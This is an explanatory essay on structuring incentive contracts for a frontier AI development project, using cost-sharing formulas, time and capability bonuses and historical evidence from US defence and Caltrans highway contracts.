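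Gains outside the contract have the opposite effect. A laboratory that can sell a more capable model to its own customers may spend more than 10 on a capability point, because the 2 it earns from the project is only part of its gain. The bonus is then too large, even though the project applied the rule correctly.

### Working back from a draft bonus

Rearranging the rule gives B = P / s, so any bonus in a draft contract implies a value, even if nobody meant to set one. If an official proposes 10 a month because it looks reasonable beside a target fee of 80, that bonus implies that a month is worth 50. If the project thinks a month is worth only 25, the laboratory will have a reason to spend up to twice what it should to save one.

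This check is useful because buyers often start by dividing the fee. In the Navy's F/A-18E/F development contract, half of the fee depended on technical performance, and 70 per cent of that half on measurable performance. Percentages like these imply a dollar value for each unit of performance once the size of the fee and the contractor's share are known. Hildebrandt found that the Navy had not formally based the contract on any of the models he describes.

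The share ratio and the bonuses have to change together. Suppose the parties agree late in the negotiation to move from 80/20 to 50/50 but leave the monthly bonus at 5. The implied value of a month saved drops from 25 to 10, so the laboratory will not spend 15 to finish a month earlier. To keep a month's value at 25, the bonus should rise to 12.5.

If the contractor's share varies with cost, the same bonus implies different values for an improvement. The F/A-18E/F contract had shares of 0.4 for savings and 0.25 for overruns, so a $1 million bonus would imply a value of $2.5 million in the savings range and $4 million in the overrun range. Between those ranges, the fee did not change with cost, so the contractor could gain from the bonus however much the improvement cost.

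The same thing happens at the ends of a cost formula. Once the laboratory's fee in a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract reaches its minimum, at a cost of 1,300, further spending costs the laboratory nothing, so it would gain from spending 100 of the project's money to earn a bonus of 5. Past the point of total assumption in a fixed-price-incentive contract, the laboratory's share is 1, so it pays every extra dollar itself. With the same bonus of 5 for saving a month, it would refuse to spend 6 to save a month that the project values at 25. A project should therefore test its bonuses at every cost where the contract might plausibly finish.

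### Two ways to find the value

When an improvement saves the buyer money later, its value is the amount saved. More reliable aircraft need less maintenance, and the buyer may need fewer of them to keep the same number ready to fly. Hildebrandt calls this the cost-effectiveness model. The buyer estimates how procurement and operating costs would fall as performance rises, and discounts future savings to their present value. The buyer needs these estimates only for the range of performance it would accept.

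For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is probably its running cost. If a more efficient model saves the project 3 a year in computing for four years, the improvement is worth a little under 12 today, and the bonus at an 80/20 split would be a little under 2.4.

Many improvements don't produce savings that the buyer can find in a budget. Hildebrandt gives the example of a carrier-based aircraft, whose weight must stay below a limit. Reducing the weight further makes launches and landings easier and may increase the aircraft's range. For such improvements, the buyer has to state how much it would be willing to pay, an approach Hildebrandt calls the best-value model. He suggests that the programme manager do this, since the manager knows what else the budget has to cover.

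Stated values are easy to get wrong, but the project can check them against the target. At the target, one more unit of performance should be worth about what the parties expect it to cost. If the project values a capability point at 10 and its engineers expect the next one to cost 3, the target is too low or the value is too high. The project can also work back from the draft bonus to the value it implies, because an official who finds it hard to put a value on a month may still recognise that 50 is too much.

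Hildebrandt's *Performance Incentives and Award Fees* lists what each incentive model requires the buyer to know. This model requires only the relative value of extra performance and the final accounting cost, which Hildebrandt considers modest demands compared with those of the other models.

Members of a joint international project would have to agree on the value of a month, a political difficulty that a single ministry does not face. One member might think a month is worth 40 and another 10, but the contract can contain only one figure. The members need to settle that figure before they ask for offers, since bidders will base their plans on it. American defence rules already require something similar for reliability and maintainability. Under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* (2026), if a weapon programme will use incentive fees or penalties tied to those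 specifications, the solicitation must include the terms. The rule also covers embedded software.

### Minimums, maximums and the scale between them

A performance bonus needs a range, from the lowest result the buyer will accept to the highest it has asked for. American defence documents call these the threshold and the objective. The contractor must reach the threshold whatever the fee. The buyer should pay nothing extra for exceeding the objective, because it has declared no value for further improvement.

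The simplest scale between those limits is a straight line through the target. In Hildebrandt's version of the rule, the fee rises or falls by s times the value of the difference from target performance. At 2 a point, a laboratory three points above target gains 6 and one three points below loses 6. The slope can change if the value of a point changes. If the project valued points beyond the fifth at only 5 each, the bonus for those points should fall from 2 to 1.

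One measure in the F/A-18E/F contract was the aircraft's empty weight. The Navy split the fee for weight unevenly across three stages, paying 20 per cent on the weight at the critical design review, 30 per cent at first flight and 50 per cent at contract completion.

| Empty weight at completion, in pounds | Part of the fee earned |
|---|---|
| 31,064 | −20% |
| 30,864 | 0 |
| 30,514 to 30,614 (target) | 90% |
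| 30,264 | 100% |
| 30,064 | 120% |

Removing 250 pounds, from 30,864 pounds to the top of the target band, was worth 90 per cent of the fee. Removing another 250 pounds, starting from the bottom of the band, was worth only another 10 per cent. That might reflect a difference in value, if weight above the target caused serious trouble on a carrier. But the next 200 pounds were worth 20 per cent, so the average reward per pound rose to two and a half times that of the previous 250. It is hard to think of an operational reason for that increase. The Navy may have wanted to reserve something extra for an exceptional result.

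A scale made of large steps distorts decisions more. Suppose the project paid nothing for the first four capability points above target and 10 for reaching the fifth, the same total as five bonuses of 2. A laboratory that could gain three points at a cost of 5 each, but did not expect to reach the fifth, would not try, although the project values those three points at 30. A laboratory that already had four points would be willing to spend up to 50 on the fifth, which is worth 10 to the project. It would also have a strong reason to dispute the test result if it scored just below the step.

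A stepped fee makes sense when the value to the buyer jumps at a threshold. If a satellite must be ready for a particular launch, finishing a week after the launch may be little better than finishing six months after it. The F/A-18E/F contract paid its whole fee for fatigue testing if the contractor met the specified test dates, and the Navy held back certain funds until the aircraft first flew. For most capability scores and delivery dates, the value probably changes gradually, and the fee should too.

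### Paying for time

The value of a month is what the buyer loses by waiting. That loss might include the benefits of using the system or the cost of keeping an older one in service. The Department of Defense's *Incentives Guidebook* lists cost-of-delay analysis as one tool for estimating it.

The estimated value of finishing a month early should exclude savings within the contract. If finishing a month early saves 10 in salaries and computing, the laboratory already keeps 2 of that through cost sharing. Including the 10 in the estimate would reward the laboratory twice for the same saving. The project's figure of 25 must therefore include only benefits outside the contract's accounts.

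A monthly rate also works in both directions, so the laboratory gains 5 for each month it finishes before the target date and loses 5 for each month after it. A penalty that starts only after a deadline gives the laboratory no reason to finish early, however cheaply it could do so. Most of the good evidence on how much this matters comes from road construction contracts.

### Highway contracts with time incentives

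Roadworks delay drivers, and under an ordinary contract the builder bears little of that cost. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) gives the example of US 101, a highway through Silicon Valley that carries more than 175,000 commuters a day. If their time is worth $10 an hour, a half-hour delay each way would cost them $1.75 million a day. California's penalties for finishing late were at most $40,000 a day, and the deadlines were generous.

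California's transportation department, Caltrans, uses A+B bidding for some contracts. Each contractor bids a price (A) and a number of days (B). Caltrans multiplies the days by a daily charge called the user cost, adds the result to the price and chooses the lowest total. With a user cost of $15,000, a bid of $20.5 million and 150 days totals $22.75 million, which beats a bid of $20 million and 200 days, which totals $23 million. The winner must finish within the days it bid or pay a penalty for each extra day.

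Bajari and Lewis show that this works best when the user cost equals the daily loss to commuters. That is the same rule with s equal to 1, because a fixed-price builder bears the whole cost of speeding up.

Lewis and Bajari studied more than 1,300 contracts that Caltrans awarded between 2003 and 2008. Five districts used A+B bidding regularly and awarded 79 contracts that way. The study compared these with standard contracts that had also been eligible for the method, leaving out bridge resurfacing and the very largest jobs. Winning A+B bidders offered to finish in about 60 per cent of the time Caltrans' engineers had allowed, and they nearly always finished within the time they had offered. The estimated gain to commuters averaged $6.4 million a contract, while the winning bid was about $1.5 million higher than it would otherwise have been. The published version, *Procurement Contracting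 With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011), gives the reduction in completion time as 30 to 40 per cent.

Caltrans chose these contracts because they were large and often on busy roads, so the gain on an ordinary job would be smaller. The estimate also depends on cautious assumptions about traffic, under which no driver loses more than about three minutes on a trip. If the true loss were a third of the estimate, the average gain would be about $2.1 million, which is still more than the average increase in bids.

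A declared value can also be far from the real one. In these contracts, the user cost averaged about $15,200 a day, while the study estimated the loss to commuters at about $51,100. The district that used the method most took its figure mainly from the formula for late-completion penalties instead of calculating the effect on traffic. Caltrans' *Project Delivery Directive Number PD-01* sets criteria for the cost of time and requires a deputy district director to approve any departure from them. The approved figure may never be lower than the standard late-completion penalties.

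Some of the first A+B contracts had a simpler fault, which was that Caltrans set the penalty for a late day below the user cost. Each day a contractor cut from its bid improved its score by more than the penalty for finishing a day late, so contractors bid a completion time of one day. Caltrans has since made the penalty equal to the user cost. An AI project that chose between laboratories partly on promised delivery dates would need to do the same.

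Strong enough incentives can change how contractors work. After an explosion damaged a ramp between two freeways near San Francisco, the contractor C.C. Myers repaired it in 17 days instead of the estimated 50. Its owner credited a steel fabricator who made the girders quickly, a plan that let crews work while they waited for materials, and 12-hour shifts.

Bajari and Lewis estimate that contractors can save the first few days cheaply, mostly by removing slack from the schedule, but that costs then climb steeply. They simulated Caltrans using A+B bidding for every contract. A user cost equal to the full loss to commuters cut average completion time to 64 per cent of the engineers' estimate, at an extra cost to contractors of $372,000 a contract. A user cost of a tenth of the loss cut it to 76 per cent, for $44,000, and produced about four fifths of the net gain from the full user cost.

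These results come from a model and are sensitive to its details. The working paper puts the gain from the full charge at $1.52 billion, or 29 per cent of the contracts' value, and the published article puts it at $1.14 billion, or nearly 22 per cent. The shape of the cost curve still matters for anyone using P = s × B, because the rule gives the bonus that produces the largest total gain, while a buyer with a tight budget may get most of that gain from a smaller bonus. In the running example, a bonus of 2 or 3 a month might be enough to save the easy months. The laboratory would then be under less pressure to save the difficult ones, where it is more likely to cut testing or review.

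### Deadlines compared with a daily charge

*Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) uses engineers' daily records from 466 bridge and resurfacing contracts in Minnesota between 1996 and 2005. The contracts had ordinary deadlines, with a fixed penalty for each day late. About 55 per cent finished early, 11 per cent exactly on the deadline and 34 per cent late. Contractors tended to work longer days when a job needed more hours than expected. Those that finished exactly on time faced larger penalties, relative to the length of the job, than those that finished early or late.

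The deadlines achieved little for drivers. Lewis and Bajari estimated contractors' costs of speeding up and simulated other rules. Compared with no time incentive, the existing deadlines produced a gain of about $26,000 on a typical $1.2 million contract. Charging the contractor for every day of work from the start, at only 10 per cent of the cost of traffic delay, would have produced a gain of $267,000. The charge would have exposed contractors to slightly more risk from bad weather and other surprises, with a standard deviation of $12,000 in their payments. Minnesota never tried the daily charge on these contracts, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of the cost estimates.

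It does support a steady monthly rate over a single delivery deadline. The records also show that a deadline can be weakly enforced. Minnesota's engineers often waived the penalty once a road was safe to use, and contractors paid damages on only 24 per cent of late contracts. The engineers also didn't charge contractors for days lost to bad weather or design errors.

### Did faster work mean worse work?

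Contractors paid for speed might save time by doing the job badly. Bajari and Lewis tested this using the deductions Caltrans makes when a contractor breaks the terms, for example by failing to meet specifications. Deductions were slightly higher on A+B contracts, but the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for the kind of contract. They also cite a 2010 report by Gary Fick and colleagues for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which compared 455 standard contracts with 22 that had time incentives, all from one state agency, and found no significant difference in quality deductions or adjustments.

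This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. Twenty-two contracts are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The California deductions are an imprecise measure of quality because they also include penalties for lateness. They also reflect only defects that someone noticed, so they would miss a road that wears out five years early. The results are of little use for judging pure early-finish bonuses, because most of the pressure to finish quickly in the California contracts came from the bidding and from penalties for missing the promised date.

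Road builders also work under close inspection. A project engineer makes random checks on materials and compares the work with the plans, and the contractor posts a bond that the state can claim against. Because of this supervision, Lewis and Bajari assume in their Minnesota model that time incentives don't affect quality. An AI project could easily use a similar bond, but inspection would be much harder to replicate because nobody has tests for a model's safety that are as dependable as those for concrete. A laboratory in a hurry could therefore cut safety work without failing any check in the contract.

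## Combining cost, time and performance in one formula

Once it has a price for each month and each capability point, the project can put everything it pays for into a single formula. With the figures already set for the running example, all in millions of dollars, the laboratory earns:

fee = 80 + 0.2 × (1,000 − cost) + 5 × months early + 2 × capability points above target

The total cannot fall below 20 or rise above 140. Months late and points below target count as negative numbers. A laboratory that spends 950 and delivers two months early but five points short earns 80 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 90. This is a multiple-incentive contract, because the fee depends on cost and at least one other dimension.

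### The exchange rates inside the formula

The laboratory earns 5 for each month gained. To earn the same amount, it would have to save 25 in costs, because it keeps only 20 cents of each dollar saved, or improve performance by 2.5 capability points. One month is therefore worth 25 of cost or 2.5 points, and one point is worth 10 of cost or 0.4 of a month, about 12 days. These match the project's own values for a month and a point because the contractor's share scaled both bonuses down by the same factor, which cancels out when the laboratory compares them.

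With these rates, the laboratory can answer questions it would otherwise have to take to the project. Suppose another round of training would add one capability point. If it causes no delay, it is worth doing for anything under 10. If it delays delivery by a week, the delay takes away nearly 6 of that value, so the laboratory should pay no more than about 4. If it delays delivery by more than 12 days, it isn't worth doing even if it costs nothing.

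Many different results earn the same fee. All of these earn exactly 80:

| Cost | Delivery | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | On time | On target |
| 1,050 | Two months early | On target |
| 1,050 | On time | Five points above |
| 1,000 | Two months late | Five points above |
| 900 | Two months late | Five points below |

An equal-fee curve joins all such combinations. On a graph with cost along the bottom and capability up the side, and with delivery on time, the curve for a fee of 80 starts at a cost of 1,000 with capability on target. It rises by one point for every 10 of extra cost, reaching five points at 1,050 and ten at 1,100. The curve for a fee of 90 runs parallel to it, 50 to the left. The curves are straight because every point has the same value. If the project valued points beyond the fifth at only 5 each, the curves would be twice as steep above the fifth point, because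 each further point would make up for only 5 of extra cost.

Older American guides call these isofee curves. *Understanding Contractor Motivation and Contract Incentives* (Oppedahl, 1977) plots them for a development contract worth more than $200 million. The contractor bore 30 cents of each dollar of overrun. It also had a design-to-cost goal, a target for the system's later production cost, and it gained 15 cents for each dollar below that goal or lost 15 cents for each dollar above it. The contractor would earn $26.5 million by meeting both targets. It would earn the same fee if it overran on development by 10 per cent but brought the production cost 7 per cent below the goal.

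The two shares in that contract also set an exchange rate between development and production dollars. A contractor that spent an extra dollar on development to save a dollar in production would lose 30 cents and gain 15. It would therefore spend no more than 50 cents on development to save a dollar in production. The buyer may have wanted that discount, because the production savings were years away and depended on orders it might never place. If it valued both dollars equally, it should have doubled the production share to match the development share.

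### How a contractor picks its best point

The equal-fee curves show what the laboratory would earn from each result. The laboratory also needs to know which results it can achieve and at what cost. Suppose the first month saved would cost 12, the second 20 and the third 30, while the first four capability points above target would cost 4, 6, 8 and 11, as before.

| Plan | Cost | Fee |
|---|---|---|
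| Meet every target | 1,000 | 80 |
| Three months early, capability on target | 1,062 | 82.6 |
| On time, four points above target | 1,029 | 82.2 |
| Three months early, four points above target | 1,091 | 84.8 |
| Two months early, three points above target | 1,050 | 86 |

The last plan is the best because it includes every month that costs less than 25 and every point that costs less than 10, and no others. It overruns the target cost by 50 and gives the project 80 of extra value. The project gets 24 of the net gain of 30 and the laboratory gets 6, the same 80/20 split as for cost.

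On the graph, the laboratory's options form a curve that bends, because each further point costs more than the last. Its best choice is where that curve just touches the highest equal-fee curve it can reach. In Hildebrandt's version of this graph, work that turns out harder than expected moves the contractor's curve to the right, so that it touches a lower equal-fee curve, normally at a lower level of performance. The buyer would also want that level, provided the equal-fee curve matches the buyer's later savings. If a better design saves 10 in production and operation, the contractor must be able to spend exactly 10 more on development for the same fee.

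In practice, the dimensions also affect each other's costs. Suppose hurrying makes capability harder to achieve, so each month saved adds 3 to the cost of every extra point. The plan with two months and three points now costs 18 more and earns only 82.4. The laboratory earns more by saving the two months and stopping at the capability target, which costs 1,032 and earns 83.6. It gives up three points it would otherwise have delivered, although the contract hasn't changed. This is the trade-off the project wants, provided a month is really worth 25 to it and a point 10.

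### What fee limits do to the trade-offs

The exchange rates hold only while the total fee can still change. Suppose the laboratory finishes for 800, three months early and five points above target. The formula gives 80 + 40 + 15 + 10 = 145, but the fee is capped at 140. The laboratory could deliver a month later, give up 2.5 points or spend another 25 and still receive 140. Each of these would reduce the project's value by 25.

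Its choice among them will depend on its gains outside the contract. A laboratory that expects to sell a more capable model to its own customers would keep the points. It might then move engineers to a commercial product and deliver a month later, or spend 25 more on computing.

A laboratory that expects a large saving can make this decision long before the contract ends. Saving 200 raises its fee to 120, which leaves only 20 for bonuses, enough to reward four months of early delivery. Saving 300 leaves nothing for bonuses, so the laboratory has no reason to deliver early or exceed the capability target. A padded target cost has the same effect, because every 100 of padding reduces the amount left for bonuses by 20.

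The limits also move the range of incentive effectiveness.

| Delivery and capability | Cost at which the fee reaches 140 | Cost at which the fee reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months early, five points above target | 825 | 1,425 |
| Both on target | 700 | 1,300 |
| Four months late, five points below target | 550 | 1,150 |

The last row is the most worrying because the incentive disappears where it is most needed. A project that is running late with a disappointing model reaches the minimum fee after an overrun of only 150. From then on, the laboratory loses no more of its fee by spending more, delivering later or letting the model's score slip further, as long as it still meets the minimum requirements.

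One remedy is to limit each part of the fee separately. If the cost part can move the fee up or down by 30, the schedule part by 20 and the capability part by 10, together they can move it by at most 60, and good results in one area never cancel a bonus in another. But the cost part then stops changing when the cost falls below 850 or rises above 1,150. Above 1,150, the laboratory could spend more to save months and gain capability points, with the project bearing all of the extra cost. A limit on the total would prevent this.

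The project could instead keep the full cost range of 700 to 1,300 and widen the overall limits to −10 and 170. That may be hard to defend politically, and in the past it could have been illegal. According to Belden's *Defense Procurement Outcomes in the Incentive Contract Environment* (1969), the law then limited fees on cost-type research and development contracts to 15 per cent of target cost, or 150 in this example. The Defense Department had set its own lower limit of 10 per cent until Robert McNamara removed it, because low ceilings on profit left little room for incentives.

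Penalties can also reach a limit. According to Belden, the contract for the C-5A transport aircraft charged Lockheed $12,000 a day for late delivery of each of the first sixteen aircraft, up to a total of $11 million. If all sixteen were late, the penalty would reach that total at an average delay of about 57 days. Further delay would add nothing to the penalty, however much it harmed the Air Force.

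Limits protect the buyer from paying for results it never wanted and from mistakes in the formula. The project can reduce the damage that limits do by calculating the fee for the ten or twenty outcomes it thinks most likely, including the bad ones, and setting the limits beyond nearly all of them.

### When the worth of one thing depends on another

The formula so far is additive. It pays 5 for a month gained whether the model is excellent or barely acceptable. That is a simplification, because a month's earlier use of a better model is presumably worth more. An interdependent formula allows for this. In the running example, the project could add a further term to the fee:

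0.25 × months early × points above target

| Result | Change in fee, additive | Change in fee, interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Four months early, four points above | +28 | +32 |
| Four months early, four points below | +12 | +8 |
| Four months late, four points above | −12 | −16 |
| Four months late, four points below | −28 | −24 |

A month is now worth 6 to the laboratory if the model is four points above target, and 4 if it is four points below. The term also changes the value of a point, to 3 when delivery is four months early and to 1 when it is four months late. A laboratory that has fallen behind schedule therefore has less reason to improve the model. This may suit the project if a newer system will soon replace the model, since a late improvement would have little time to be useful. But a negotiator who added the term to discourage early delivery of poor models might not notice this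 other effect.

The best-known interdependent formula is NASA's Planned Interdependent Incentive Model, which comes from the Gemini programme of two-man spacecraft in the 1960s. The value it placed on performance depended on the levels of cost and schedule. Hildebrandt thinks it may be the most complex incentive contract ever used.

Officials can score cost, delivery and performance separately under an additive contract and add the results, but under a model like Gemini's they have to know the cost and delivery results before they can tell how much a given level of performance has earned. While the work is going on, the contractor can't tell its engineers what an improvement is worth without forecasting the final cost and delivery date, and that value changes whenever the forecast does.

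Gemini's timetable suggests why NASA might have wanted this. *The Prime Contracts*, part of a history of the programme, says the builder McDonnell had 15 months to produce the first spacecraft and then had to deliver another every 60 days until there were twelve. It had 23 months to produce the first docking adapter, which would join a spacecraft to a target vehicle in orbit, because docking came later in the programme. An adapter delivered two months early would have had no flight to go on, but a two-month delay might have held up the docking missions. Setting the same price per month for every item and stage would have suited such a programme badly.

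The value of performance can also depend on cost because the buyer's budget is limited. A buyer with money left in its budget may be willing to pay 10 for another capability point. If the contract has already overrun by 300 and the buyer has had to cut other programmes to cover it, the same point may be worth only 5. In an additive formula, the point is worth 10 at any cost within the range of incentive effectiveness.

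This accuracy requires the buyer to supply many more values. If a contract distinguishes five levels each of cost, delivery and performance, an additive scheme needs at most fifteen entries, while a fully interdependent one needs 125, one for each combination. The members of a joint AI project would have to agree on all 125, when they might struggle to agree on what one month is worth.

Near the targets, the interdependent formula's extra accuracy hardly matters. In the running example, one month and one point earn 7 under the additive version and 7.25 under the interdependent one. Where the dependence is strong, a minimum requirement may be simpler. If a model is useless to the project below a certain score, the project can refuse delivery until the model reaches that score, instead of adjusting the value of every month.

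### How the method spread in the 1960s

The Defense Department's first *Incentive Contracting Guide*, in 1962, strongly recommended performance incentives for development contracts, and Harbridge House and other organisations began running courses on them. By 1966, General Dynamics could gain $26.25 million or lose $8.75 million depending on the performance of the F-111 aircraft, according to trade press figures cited by Belden. It also received $875,000 because the first successful flight test of the aircraft's movable wings came ahead of schedule.

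The designs varied widely. In one space contract, which Belden does not name, performance meant the proportion of commands that the spacecraft carried out, with a target of 80 per cent. The contractor paid a penalty for late delivery but earned nothing for early delivery. It could therefore recover through the fee some of the money it spent to avoid a delay, but none of the money it spent to finish early.

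A pricing office in the Air Force's Space Systems Division sponsored the research that gave these contracts a common method. In reports from 1966 and 1967, the Air Force Academy team combined its bonus rule with equal-fee curves. Harbridge House had independently developed a similar method. Hildebrandt's account of the 1967 team's influence is not independent, because he was a member of the team. But the Air Force did act on the team's recommendation to set up a review office.

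That office opened in Los Angeles in 1968 as the Program Office for Evaluating and Structuring Multiple-incentive Contracts. It had to review every multiple-incentive contract worth more than $5 million, and it examined 150 in two and a half years. A reviewer could use the Academy's method to check the value that each draft bonus implied. The office closed around 1972.

In October 1969, the Defense Department and NASA issued a joint *Incentive Contracting Guide* based largely on the same ideas. In the guide, performance incentives were meant to let the contractor know what the government wanted and, more importantly, to tie the contractor's profit directly to the value of its combined results in all areas. The guide also covered award fees, which NASA had already used extensively, and explained the Gemini model in detail. The Army adopted the guide as its own manual, which a government catalogue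 lists under Army Department's *Field manual FM (series). 38-34* (1969).

The guide discussed at length what contractors want besides the fee, including growth, reputation, follow-on business and work for idle staff and equipment. But both the guide and the review office deliberately left these goals out when structuring contracts. This kept the method simple enough to use, but it required assuming that a contractor tries to earn as much as it can on the current contract.

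### Why buyers turned to award fees

During the 1970s, Defense Department officials began to doubt whether such complicated contracts were practical, and by about 1980 buyers had largely turned to award fees. Vern Edwards gave the usual explanation in *Need incentive examples* (Edwards, bauerbg and Richter, 2000), a discussion on the Wifcon website. He wrote that multiple formulas fell out of favour in the late 1970s because their "extreme complexity" made effective trade-offs hard to design, and that award fees therefore replaced them.

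In 1969, Belden called the interdependencies in large contracts extremely complex and listed three special tools for handling them, including NASA's Gemini method and the Academy group's system of equal-fee analysis. The contract that Oppedahl studied had a twelve-page clause solely for adjusting the production-cost goal if the government changed the number of systems it ordered or the rate of delivery.

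As clauses like that one suggest, even parties who design a formula well may have to renegotiate the target cost, the delivery date, the performance targets and the rates that connect them whenever the buyer changes the work. Decades later, Hildebrandt still listed contract changes among the unsolved problems of incentive contracting. An award-fee board, by contrast, can take a change into account when it next meets. The need to renegotiate may be the most serious practical objection to a detailed formula for frontier AI development, where the specification might change every few months.

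Doubts that contractors were motivated mainly by profit also grew in the 1970s, including among economists. Oppedahl argued that on a particular contract a company might care more about survival, growth, market share or prestige, and that an incentive aimed at the wrong motive would fail. An award-fee board can at least respond to some behaviour that the accounts don't show.

The other explanation is that contracting fashion changed. Hildebrandt describes the history as a series of swings in emphasis, from formulas in the 1960s to award fees around 1980 and back towards objective measures after the criticism of award fees in 2005. In the late 1970s, the Air Force paid for research on using award fees more effectively, much as it had paid for research on formulas a decade earlier. The later research led to Hunt's *Use of the Award Fee in Air Force System and Subsystem Acquisition*. Individual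 managers had preferences too. In a memorandum released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys America's spy satellites, an official sought authority to use his own special incentive structure for critical satellite contracts instead of the usual multiple-incentive formula. He had negotiated his structure personally with the heads of the companies.

Complexity can explain why buyers stopped using contracts like Gemini's, but it explains less convincingly why they abandoned simple ones. A formula with three terms and two limits fits on one page, and if complexity had been the only problem, buyers would probably have kept using formulas of that size. Yet in 2000 Edwards and colleagues had trouble finding even one cost-plus-incentive-fee contract that also rewarded performance or delivery. Their search was informal, and one of them did find an Energy Department contract that combined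 several cost and performance incentives with an award fee. Still, the scarcity suggests that habit was part of the reason. Once the review office had closed and officials had learned to run award-fee boards, fewer people would have known how to write even a simple formula.

### The mixed contract for the F/A-18E/F

The Navy's development contract for the F/A-18E/F fighter in the 1990s was the main exception, and its fee was anything but simple. It combined a formula for cost, a formula for measurable technical performance and an award fee for the rest. Hildebrandt gives a simplified version in which the cost part of the fee ranged from −2 to 9, on a target cost of 101, and the other parts could add up to 6. If the Navy's percentages applied to that 6, it divided as follows:

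| What the fee depended on | How the Navy decided it | Percentage | Amount out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable technical performance | Formula | 35 | 2.1 |
| Other technical performance | Judgement | 15 | 0.9 |
| Programme management and logistics | Judgement | 50 | 3.0 |

Officials therefore decided nearly two thirds of the fee for everything except cost. They judged schedule mainly as part of programme management.

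The measurable part included the aircraft's empty weight, flight hours between failures, maintenance hours per flight hour, and how reliably the built-in tests found faults. It also included the aircraft's range on escort and attack missions, its spare power for climbing and accelerating, its approach speed, and the wind it needed over the carrier's deck for launch.

With so many measures, each one was worth little. If ten measures had shared the 2.1 equally, each would have been worth 0.21. In the overrun range, the contractor bore 25 cents of each dollar, so it would have accepted at most 0.84 in extra cost, less than 1 per cent of the target cost, to earn the whole amount for any one measure. The Navy may have valued some of these qualities much more highly. Adding measures to a fixed pool lowers the implied value of each, even though a longer list makes the buyer look more demanding.

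The cost formula and the other parts of the fee also had separate limits. In the simplified version, the contractor could therefore have improved its results at the Navy's expense once costs passed 129. The only restraint would have been the officials grading its cost management.

The mixture let the Navy measure performance where it had good measures and use judgement for the rest. But the contractor could calculate trade-offs only within the measured part. It could work out how much to spend on removing another hundred pounds of weight, but not whether the officials would give it more credit for spending the same money on better logistics.

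## What past incentive contracts achieved

Robert McNamara claimed that the Defense Department saved ten cents on every dollar it moved from cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to fixed-price or incentive contracts, and the department used that rate to calculate the savings it reported. Belden knew of no specific basis for the figure. When a congressman told a department official that he couldn't prove it, the official replied that it couldn't be proved either way.

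McNamara gave each service a yearly goal for reducing its fixed-fee contracts and checked progress himself. In the figures Belden used, these contracts fell from nearly a third of awards in fiscal year 1962 to 12 per cent in 1964, below that year's goal of 19.1 per cent. Hildebrandt's figures for 1960 to 1964 show a similar fall. The goals gave officials a reason to write incentive contracts even when nobody could estimate the cost well, so the contracts of these years are an imperfect test of incentive contracting.

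### Early comparisons with fixed-fee contracts

Early studies compared final costs with target costs. In a 1966 study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Defense Department, Cross compared 93 cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts with 43 incentive contracts. According to Arnold, McNicol and Fasana (2009), in *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes*, costs on the incentive contracts were 6.3 percentage points lower relative to target. Their fees were 2.8 points higher, which left an apparent saving of 3.5 points.

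Irving N. Fisher's 1968 study for RAND covered about a thousand Air Force contracts. Fixed-price-incentive contracts did 5.1 points better on cost than fixed-fee ones but paid about 3 points more in fee, leaving an apparent net saving of 2.1 points. Even if all of the apparent saving was real, the incentive contracts saved 2 to 3.5 cents on the dollar, at most about a third of what McNamara claimed.

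Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts, which are more likely to be used for frontier AI development, did less well. Belden compared his results with Fisher's and with those of Troy Jones, an Air Force officer who studied 345 of the service's contracts. The table shows the average overrun as a percentage, and negative numbers are underruns.

| Study | Fixed-price-incentive | Cost-plus-incentive-fee | Cost-plus-fixed-fee |
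|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | −3.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Jones | −1.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Belden | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Fisher divided overruns by final cost instead of target cost, which makes his figures slightly lower. In Jones's sample, cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts overran by 5 percentage points more than fixed-fee ones. In the other two samples, they overran by less than fixed-fee contracts, but only by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

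Belden studied 834 contracts from all three services, worth over $4 billion in total. After he adjusted for whether the work was production or research and development, the differences between his averages for each contract type were small enough to be due to chance. The buyer still paid more profit on fixed-price-incentive contracts, where final profit averaged 9.1 per cent of cost, than on fixed-fee ones, where it averaged 7.0 per cent. Belden included only contracts that the department had both awarded and completed within six years, so his sample leaves out the longest programmes.

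All three studies measure overruns against target costs that had already changed during the work. In Belden's sample, agreed changes raised the target cost by an average of 58.1 per cent, and final costs then exceeded the new targets by only 1.8 per cent. A change may be extra work that the buyer wanted, or it may be an overrun that both sides agreed to treat as a change. If contractors were using changes to hide overruns, contracts with larger changes would have smaller overruns. Belden checked for this and found no close relationship.

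He also checked company accounts for signs of greater efficiency. At large manufacturers that depended heavily on defence and space work, sales per dollar of assets fell from 2.21 in 1962 to 1.98 in 1967, continuing an earlier decline. Sales per employee rose, but no faster than at firms with almost no such work. This comparison would probably miss a saving of two or three per cent, because so much else affects a company's accounts.

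### Did a larger share save more?

Cross and Fisher found no sign of cost sharing's intended effect, that contractors with a larger share overrun less. Belden divided 264 incentive contracts into three groups by the contractor's share. On average, contracts with shares up to 15 per cent overran by 0.7 per cent, those with shares between 15 and 30 per cent underran by 2.8 per cent, and those with larger shares underran by 1.6 per cent. The differences between the groups were statistically significant, but none of his eight regressions showed overruns falling steadily as the share rose. Belden had to infer each share from the final cost and profit, and errors in that calculation could hide a real relationship.

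Arnold and colleagues summarise three later studies, whose findings are no more consistent. In 1974 Launer studied 53 cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts for the Army and found that the share affected underruns but not overruns. In 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) studied 62 fixed-price-incentive contracts. Costs on these contracts averaged 0.2 per cent above target, and about half the contracts finished within 5 per cent of target. In 2001 Frazier, Cloos and Kimko studied 26 incentive contracts for IDA and found that larger shares went with lower cost growth. Arnold and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the GAO found an effect of the share, so the GAO study can't be used as evidence for or against one.

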